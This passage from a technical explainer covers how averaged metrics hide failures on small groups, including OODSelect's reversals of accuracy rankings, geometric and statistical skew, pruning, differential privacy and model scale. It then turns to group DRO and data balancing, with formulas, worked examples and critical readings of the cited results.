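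Average accuracy can mislead someone choosing between models because it weights each group by its share of the data. Suppose one model gets 92% of the majority group and 40% of the minority group right, and another gets 94% and 36%. With a 90/10 mix, the second model has the higher average accuracy, at 88.2% compared with 86.8%. With an even mix, its average is lower, at 65% compared with 66%.

### How OODSelect searches for reversals

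Liang and colleagues knew which examples belonged to the minority. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for similar groups without using group labels. Their method, OODSelect, searches the new data for a subset on which the usual ranking reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on the subset. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, the usual term for new data of this kind.) It works as follows:

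1. Choose a source of familiar data and a source of new data. For chest X-rays, the familiar data came from four collections, including CheXpert and PadChest, and the new data was MIMIC-CXR.
2. Train many models on the familiar data, varying their architecture, starting weights and settings. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset. Measure each model's accuracy on familiar examples held back from training.
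3. Run every model on every new example and record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Pick a subset size, S, and search for S new examples on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their accuracy on familiar data.
5. Repeat the search for other values of S.

There are far too many possible subsets to check one by one in step 4. OODSelect instead gives each new example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

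corr(A, B) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

Here A is the list of the models' accuracies on familiar data, B is the list of their weighted accuracies on the new data, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The second term penalises weights that do not add up to S, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The weights tend to settle near 0 or 1, so they effectively select a subset of the new data. The search can miss the subset with the most negative correlation, so there may be larger reversals than the ones it finds.

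Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of about −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset that met this threshold in each dataset. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| New data | Examples | Correlation on all | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
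|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Object photos (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
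| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often gave stronger reversals. On a subset of 30,000 chest X-rays (42% of the total), the correlation was −0.99, so the models' ranking was almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on familiar data.

The rank correlations weaken two of the results. For the sketches, the rank correlation was positive at every subset size from 50 images up, so the negative Pearson correlation probably reflects a few outlying models. For hospital 5, the rank correlation was positive at 60,000 slides but reached −0.71 at 15,000, about a tenth of the data.

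In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This range matches the subset sizes, but a correlation of −0.3 or −0.5 is only a tendency across many models, so the best model on familiar data need not be the worst on the subset.

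Subset sizes can also exaggerate the extent of the reversal, because a large subset on which better models do worse may contain many images on which the models hardly differ. Suppose better models do worse on 1,000 images, and every model gets another 9,000 right. On all 10,000 images, the differences in accuracy between models are a tenth as large, but the models' order is the same and the correlation barely changes.

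### Would a search find reversals anywhere?

A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation might find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If the search had merely picked up chance errors in the first set of models, the correlation should have been close to zero in the last set.

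Related models could still share the same quirks, so the researchers repeated the experiment with different architecture families in the search and the final test. ResNets, for example, appeared in only one of the two. The reversal on chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear.

They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets of the chest X-rays had a correlation of about 0.84 at most of the larger sizes, much like the full set, so taking a subset does not by itself reverse the ranking. Choosing the images least like the familiar data, as measured by the image model CLIP, did not produce the reversals either. The large chest X-ray subset that OODSelect chose had about the same share of "no finding" images as the full set (39% compared with 38%), so it did not simply contain more patients of one class.

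Label errors are harder to rule out. A good model tends to give the true answer for a mislabelled image and is marked wrong, while a weak model sometimes matches the wrong label by luck. Better models would then score lower, including held-out ones. To check whether difficulty or random label errors could explain the reversals, Salaudeen and colleagues looked at the examples that models misclassified most often. They describe the correlation on these examples as near zero. It was zero for the 1,000 hardest X-rays but −0.44 for the hardest 7,500, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose. On the slides from hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74 for the hardest 2,500 and 0.26 for OODSelect's subset of that size. Difficult or mislabelled examples may therefore explain part of the effect, but not the much stronger reversals on chest X-rays.

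Because the split divided the models but not the images, it shows that the ranking reverses for other models on the same X-rays. It doesn't show whether the ranking would also reverse for next year's patients at the same hospital. Predicting that would require knowing what the selected patients have in common.

The evidence on this is thin. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of cases had the label for other pleural conditions, compared with 61% in the full set, and the mix of sex, race and support devices also differed significantly. These differences are too small to define a group that a hospital could recognise. For Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded images included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the selected images, but the descriptions were inconsistent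 and included "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs.

The reversals also did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, when the researchers tested them without first training them on these datasets. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this does not show the models are robust, because the data treated as familiar and the data treated as new may both have been unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data.

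Salaudeen and colleagues claim in their conference abstract only that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of averaging over mixed examples, but in the preprint they say that it often is. The chest X-ray and CivilComments results support the weaker claim well. The stronger claim rests on seven test sets, and for two of them the rank correlation did not reverse on the largest subset.

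## Why training on average loss fails small groups

Empirical risk minimisation, the standard training method behind the gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA, gives every training example the same weight. A small group therefore has little influence on the average loss. This is one cause of poor worst-group accuracy, but it can't be the only one, because large networks fail on small groups at test time even after fitting nearly every training example.

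### What the average loss rewards

Suppose a group makes up a fraction w of the training data, and a change to the model lowers the average loss on the rest of the data by d. The overall average loss still falls as long as the group's own average loss rises by less than d(1 − w)/w. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, (1 − w)/w is 999, so a fall of 0.001 in the average loss on the rest of the data outweighs a rise of 0.9 in the group's.

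A model with enough capacity may fit both groups and avoid this trade-off, but a small model may not. Imagine 1,000 photographs of birds, 950 on their usual background and 50 on an unusual one. A very small classifier can use the bird's shape or the background, but not both. If it uses shape, it classifies 90% of the birds in each group correctly.

| Feature used | Errors, usual background | Errors, unusual background | Average error | Worst-group error |
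|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 95 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Background | 0 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 5% | 100% |

Training for the lowest average error selects the background. Shape would win only if more than 10% of the birds were on unusual backgrounds.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a similar trade-off exists in linear regression. Relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

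In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. Models trained on the average loss had high worst-group error at every size. When they reweighted the loss so that each group counted equally, the smallest CelebA network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, less than half that of the much larger ResNet-50s trained on the average loss.

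However, those ResNet-50s had little training loss left, so a tradeoff in loss between groups doesn't fully explain their failures. Many models can fit the same training data, so we also need to explain why training tends to produce one that relies on the spurious feature.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why models use spurious features even in tasks they could solve perfectly without them. In one task, a linear classifier had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each image came with an extra number, either +B or −B, that usually matched the label. The classifier used this number even though the digit alone was enough to separate the two classes. The stronger the correlation in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy when the researchers reversed the correlation at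 test time.

Under some conditions, gradient descent moves towards the max-margin classifier as training continues. This classifier leaves the widest possible gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples. They don't prove why, but they suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature needs weights large enough to separate the whole dataset. One that uses it can classify the majority correctly with one modest extra weight, and needs only enough additional weight to separate the few minority examples. This takes less total weight, so the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature. The researchers call this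 difference in required weights a geometric skew.

They also derived limits on how much the classifier relies on the feature. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature is always +1 or −1, its weight v satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, for example, v is at least 0.6. Reversing the feature then lowers a majority example's score by at least 1.2, so an example that scored 1 falls below zero and the classifier gets it wrong. As the correlation disappears, r approaches 1 and the upper limit on v approaches zero.

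The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues found similar failures in neural networks. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet on cat and dog photographs, most with a blue tint and a few with a green one. The tint was not correlated with the label, yet accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points or more when every test image was green. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which a person would not notice.

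### Statistical skew

A model trained by gradient descent can also rely on a spurious feature that the max-margin classifier would ignore, because training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples have about the same loss and push on the weights about equally. If the spurious feature matches the label in a share p of examples, those examples push its weight up and the rest push it down, so the net push is proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. At p = 95%, this is 90% of the push that a perfectly reliable feature of the same size would get.

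Later updates can undo the mistake, but they shrink as the model fits the data better. In the linear tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the spurious feature's contribution to the score, relative to the reliable features' contribution, falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to a million. The upper limit on this relative contribution also contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

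To isolate this effect, the researchers made two copies of every image in a dataset, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which examples the classifier has to separate, so this adds no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced version still relied more on the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

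For linear classifiers in these easy tasks, the two skews appear to account for all reliance on the spurious feature, since that reliance disappears when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on real data to fail in other ways too.

### Larger models and memorisation

Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting the loss to counteract a group's small size stops working when the model is large. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet10 network from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they fed images through a fixed network and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. They also made a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority. The table shows worst-group test error with the reweighted loss.

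| Dataset | Best small model | Models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error fell as the models grew. The large models also classified every minority training example correctly, so they must have fitted those examples using patterns that did not carry over to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues informally call this memorising.

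They argue that training favours models that memorise as few examples as possible. In the synthetic dataset, if the real feature gives the wrong answer for 20% of all examples, a model that uses it must memorise about 600 examples to fit the training data. If the spurious feature is almost noiseless, a model that uses it needs to memorise only the 300 minority examples.

In a simplified linear model, the squared size of the weights provably grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but with the total number of examples if it uses the real one. The proof also shows that with a large enough majority and a clear enough spurious feature, the large model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing.

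Reweighting doesn't help the large model because, once the data are separable, the max-margin classifier is the same whatever the weights. Removing majority examples helps because a model that relies on the real feature then has less to memorise. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4% of the training data, but a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. On the synthetic data, large models also did best when the groups were equal in size or they replaced the spurious feature with noise.

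Larger models are not always worse for small groups. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, using ordinary training without group weights. Larger models did about as well on the worst group as smaller ones, or better. Networks trained from scratch didn't improve with size, but pretrained ones did on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet18's. On CelebA, size made little difference.

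The two studies are compatible, because Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size hurt worst-group accuracy only with a reweighted loss. Under ordinary training, their small models already did poorly on the worst group, so increasing size could not lower that accuracy much further.

### Poor labels and subtle features

Wrong labels can hurt a group at any model size. A model that minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, learns to output the share of similar training examples that carry each label. Suppose the training labels in MURA had the same error rates as the ones the radiologist reviewed, with 60% of degenerative cases and 92% of fractures marked abnormal. Even a model that recognised both conditions perfectly would minimise its loss by scoring them 0.60 and 0.92. It would rate degenerative cases as less likely to be abnormal than fractures, and more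 data with the same errors would not change this.

A model is more likely to rely on a spurious feature when the real one is subtle. In the synthetic experiments, large models did worse on the minority group as the spurious feature became clearer relative to the real one. A chest drain is often easier to see than a small collapsed lung, which may be why the pneumothorax model relied on drains.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found both problems among images that are hard for networks to classify. They pruned networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by setting many of the networks' weights to zero. They then identified the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. In a separate step, 85 participants examined 1,230 images without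 knowing for which ones the answer had changed.

| Property | Images whose answer changed | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Blur or other corruption | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Even unpruned networks got only 39.81% of the images whose answers changed right, compared with 76.75% of all images. Some of this gap comes from how the images were selected, since an answer is more likely to change if the networks' confidence in it was already low.

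### Pruning

Developers prune networks to make them cheaper to run, and overall accuracy often falls only slightly. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from their ImageNet networks, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 72.60%. For 637 of the 1,000 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. Relative to the overall change, the classes that lost accuracy lost more than the others gained.

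*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar test on CelebA. Removing 95% of the model's weights lowered accuracy at recognising blond hair from 94.73% to 93.39%. The false positive rate rose by 49.54% for men but only 6.32% for women. Hooker and colleagues link the difference to the shortage of blond men in the training data.

The link is doubtful, because a false positive here is a man without blond hair whom the network calls blond, and such men are a large group. Converting the relative changes into error rates gives a different picture:

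| Error | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond, classified as blond | 0.9% → 1.4% | 4.1% → 4.4% |
| Blond, classified as not blond | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |

Pruning raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points for blond men, the smallest group, and by nearly 8 for blond women. Blond men had by far the highest error rate after pruning, but most of that error was there before. The individual images provide stronger evidence that pruning affects rare groups, because uncommon attributes were over-represented among the images whose predictions changed.

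### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each example, which determines the direction and size of that example's effect on the weights. It clips any gradient longer than a set limit, then adds random noise to the sum.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained networks on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, the networks classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With differentially private training, they classified 98% of the 2s correctly but only 77% of the 8s.

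A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network depended heavily on those few gradients. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12, versus less than 3 for common digits. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 therefore removed more of the signal from the 8s, and the noise obscured much of what remained. Accuracy on 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, so most of the drop came from combining them.

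The researchers found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. When they used private training for a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, it lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. A classifier that labeled tweets positive or negative lost more accuracy on African-American English. But group size was not the only factor. In a set of wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare.

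### Larger models and more varied data

Pretraining on large, general datasets can help small groups, but making the model bigger does not reliably help them. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified images from text descriptions, without training on the benchmarks' examples. The highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 89.2%, about twice that of the ResNet-50s trained on CelebA.

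The researchers also used UrbanCars, whose images show city or country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the object are both spurious features. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations across all the models. The last row gives the average change when only model size increased.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
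|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Change with larger model, in points | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |

The average fall in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is weak evidence that increasing model size does harm. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 26 comparisons and fell in 13, and many of the comparisons share a model, so they are not independent. The average fall comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families. In the other 17 comparisons, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on average.

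Results for language models are similarly mixed. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Held and colleagues (2025) in which larger models, trained on the same amount of data, had wider performance gaps between some varieties of English. In *DialectLLM* (2026), larger models were better at identifying a conversation's dialect, but the improvement levelled off, and Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly only 33% of the time.

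*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task with a strong spurious correlation in the training data, the largest model did best with one training method and the smallest with two others. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models also rely on spurious links between sentence structure and subject area, although it did not test reasoning models.

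The amount and variety of training data seem to matter more than model size. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) found that performance followed scaling trends more closely for world regions whose cities appeared more often in the pretraining data, with a rank correlation of 0.8. The correlation is with how predictably performance improved, not with how much it improved.

Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute the whole difference to curation, but the two averages cover different kinds of model. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B averaged 62.0%, the same as those trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, a dataset of equal size.

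More direct evidence comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tested large vision-language models on images built around many different spurious correlations. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 51.45% right, about 11 points better than guessing. Across the models, accuracy was 31 to 50 points lower than on images without the misleading feature. Prompting did not fix the problem. Fine-tuning on varied spurious correlations improved accuracy on kinds absent from the fine-tuning data, but accuracy on ordinary images fell as the share of examples with spurious correlations in that data grew.

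## Group distributionally robust optimisation

When every training example has a group label, developers can use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss on its worst group instead of its average loss. Sagawa and colleagues, who created Waterbirds, developed an efficient algorithm for group DRO, but found that it does little for large networks unless something stops them from fitting their training data perfectly.

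### The objective

Let L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ be a model's average losses on m groups. Standard training minimises w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₘLₘ, where the weights are the groups' prevalences in the training data. The groups may occur in different proportions when people use the model, so group DRO considers every possible mix. Write q₁, q₂, …, qₘ for the groups' shares of a mix. Each share is at least 0, and they add up to 1. Group DRO looks for the model with the lowest loss under its least favourable mix:

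minimise over models [ maximum over q of (q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₘLₘ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets equals the largest group loss. The loss of any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and a mix that contains only the worst group reaches that limit. Geometrically, the possible mixes form a simplex, which for three groups is a triangle. The loss is linear in q, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where one group has a share of 1 and the others have 0.

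A model with a loss of at most 0.3 in every group also has a loss of at most 0.3 on any mix of those groups. This guarantee may not hold if the data within a group changes, such as when a new scanner alters every patient's images. The model can also fail on a subgroup within one of the listed groups.

Other forms of distributionally robust optimisation train a model for the worst case among all distributions close enough to the training data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can produce overly pessimistic models, because the worst distribution may be implausible. Using known groups to define the distributions keeps them realistic.

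### The algorithm

One way to minimise the largest loss is to train on whichever group is currently doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind was sometimes unstable. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size and the loss is the model's loss on that example.
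3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model by gradient descent on the example, with the step scaled by the group's new weight.

The full-batch version updates all the weights at once, using each group's average loss. Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are L₁ = 0.2 and L₂ = 1.0, and η is 1. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2, or about 0.61, and the second becomes 0.5 × e^1.0, or about 1.36. Dividing by their sum of 1.97 gives weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. The model then takes a gradient step to reduce 0.31L₁ + 0.69L₂.

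If the losses never changed, each update would multiply the ratio of the weights by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and the second group would have 98% of the weight after five updates. Normally the second group's loss falls as the model trains on it more heavily, and the weight shifts back once another group has a higher loss. The weights do not depend on group size, so the 56 waterbirds on land can receive as much weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

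Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges under certain conditions. The loss must be convex in the model's parameters, which means that the loss surface is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. The parameters, the loss and its gradient must also stay within fixed limits, R, B and G. After T steps, take the average of all the parameter settings along the way. The expected amount by which its worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible value is then at most

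2m √(10(R²G² + B² ln m)/T)

Halving this limit takes four times as many steps. The theorem does not cover the neural networks in the experiments, because their loss is not convex, but the algorithm worked well on them.

### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

A network with zero loss on every training example has zero average loss and zero worst-group loss, so it is optimal for both standard training and group DRO. It may still fail on new examples from the smallest groups.

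To prevent a perfect fit, Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds of regularisation. One was an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the network's weights to the loss. They used a multiple of 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, compared with the usual 0.0001. In other experiments they stopped training early, after one pass through the image datasets or three passes through MultiNLI. The table shows how worst-group test accuracy changed when they replaced standard training with group DRO.

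| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

Without extra regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds, but much less than it did with a penalty or early stopping.

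Regularisation alone made standard training worse for the smallest groups of images. A restricted network can't fit every example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With a strong ℓ2 penalty, standard training on Waterbirds reached 35.7% accuracy on the worst group's training images, while group DRO reached 97.5%. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's better fit carried over to new images. Stronger ℓ2 penalties did not help the language model on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

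### Adjusting for group size

Small groups can still have a large gap between training and test accuracy. With group DRO and a strong penalty on Waterbirds, this gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for overfitting to each group's loss and minimised the largest value of

L + C/√n

Here n is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group's training loss must therefore be about 0.23 lower for the two groups to count as equal.

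The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. C = 2 worked best on the Waterbirds validation images, while C = 4 favoured the small groups too much over the larger ones. The adjustment would not affect standard training, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

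Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. One of the methods was importance weighting, which multiplies each group's loss by a fixed weight. They implemented it by sampling all groups equally often.

| Average / worst group | Standard training | Importance weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
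| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Its lead over importance weighting was about twice the standard error on Waterbirds and less than twice on CelebA, so chance could explain much of the lead on these two image datasets. Its 12.9-point lead on MultiNLI was too large for chance to explain much of it.

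The method can improve worst-group accuracy even when the training groups are not exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers withheld the gender labels and used lipstick as a substitute, along with four irrelevant features such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the original four groups, was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training.

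### Why fixed weights may not be enough

If the loss is convex, there is a fixed set of group weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. Common choices, such as weighting each group by the inverse of its size, ignore how hard each group is to learn.

If the loss is not convex, suitable weights may not exist at all. A simplified version of the counterexample that Sagawa and colleagues give has three possible models:

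| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO selects C, because its worst-group loss is 0.6, while A and B each have a worst-group loss of 1. If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. With a convex loss, a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups, so C would not minimise the worst-group loss either.

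The counterexample concerns models that minimise the weighted loss exactly. Gradient descent often stops at a point where the loss is flat but not necessarily at its minimum, and Sagawa and colleagues note that, under some conditions, the group DRO solution is such a point for some weighted loss. The example therefore doesn't show that reweighting will do worse in practice.

### Balancing the data

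Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether group DRO does better than two simpler methods. Reweighting samples each group equally often, and subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of training settings and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

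| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO had the highest mean, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, its mean was 81.3%, the same as reweighting's and slightly below subsampling's 82.2%. The differences between these three methods were statistically significant only on MultiNLI. Subsampling was also about seven times as fast per pass through the data.

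The MultiNLI result matches the earlier one from Sagawa and colleagues, who reported 77.7% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude for this dataset. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a model has to learn other features to do well on the rest. Subsampling removes the spurious correlation but discards more than 95% of the pairs. Group DRO can give the difficult groups more weight and still train on all the pairs.

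Losing that much data did not matter on the image datasets. Subsampling reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with only 224 training images. The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on a large photograph collection, so it needed few bird images. Idrissi and colleagues therefore ask whether the benchmarks are too easy, or whether the other methods make poor use of the extra data.

They also found that reweighting and group DRO depend on regularisation much more than subsampling does. When they ruled out early stopping and strong penalties, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling. This matches the earlier finding that reweighting stops working in networks large enough to fit all their training data. A reweighted network whose training stops early may behave like a subsampled one, since it has trained on all the rare examples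 but only some of the common ones.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups can lower a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels were more useful for choosing a model than for training one. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%. Standard training with a group-labelled validation set reached 73.5%. A developer who can add group labels to only some of the data should therefore probably start with the validation set.

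### The cost to other groups

Improving a model's accuracy on the worst group usually lowers its accuracy on others. In the tuned comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. In 100,000 images with the same mix of groups as CelebA's training set, about 850 would show blond men. Group DRO raised accuracy on this group by 41 to 52 points, which would prevent 350 to 445 errors. Total errors would rise by about 2,000, so the other groups must have 2,350 to 2,450 more, or five to seven new errors for each one prevented.

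Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Mistakes about hair colour are equally trivial for everyone, so the trade looks poor in that case. For the pneumothorax model, a developer might accept many more errors on patients with chest drains, whom doctors have already diagnosed, to find more untreated patients.

A stronger objection is that fairness methods may cause "levelling down", which means making some people worse off without helping anyone. One reply is that group DRO does not reward this. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. Raising the first loss to 0.9 would shrink the gap from 0.8 to 0.1, which would improve the objective of a method that minimises the gap. It would not improve the group DRO objective, because the worst-group loss would still be 1.0.

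However, group DRO would not count it as a loss either, because its objective treats group losses of 0.2 and 1.0 as no better than 0.9 and 1.0. A developer can fix this by choosing the model with the lowest average loss among those with the same worst-group loss, or by minimising a blend of the two. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a pure worst-group objective may be too conservative. It describes a version with a parameter that trades worst-group performance against average performance, but leaves open how to set the parameter.

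These replies concern the objective, but a study of speech recognition found that, in practice, group DRO can raise both the worst group's error rate and the average error rate.

### Groups with different loss scales

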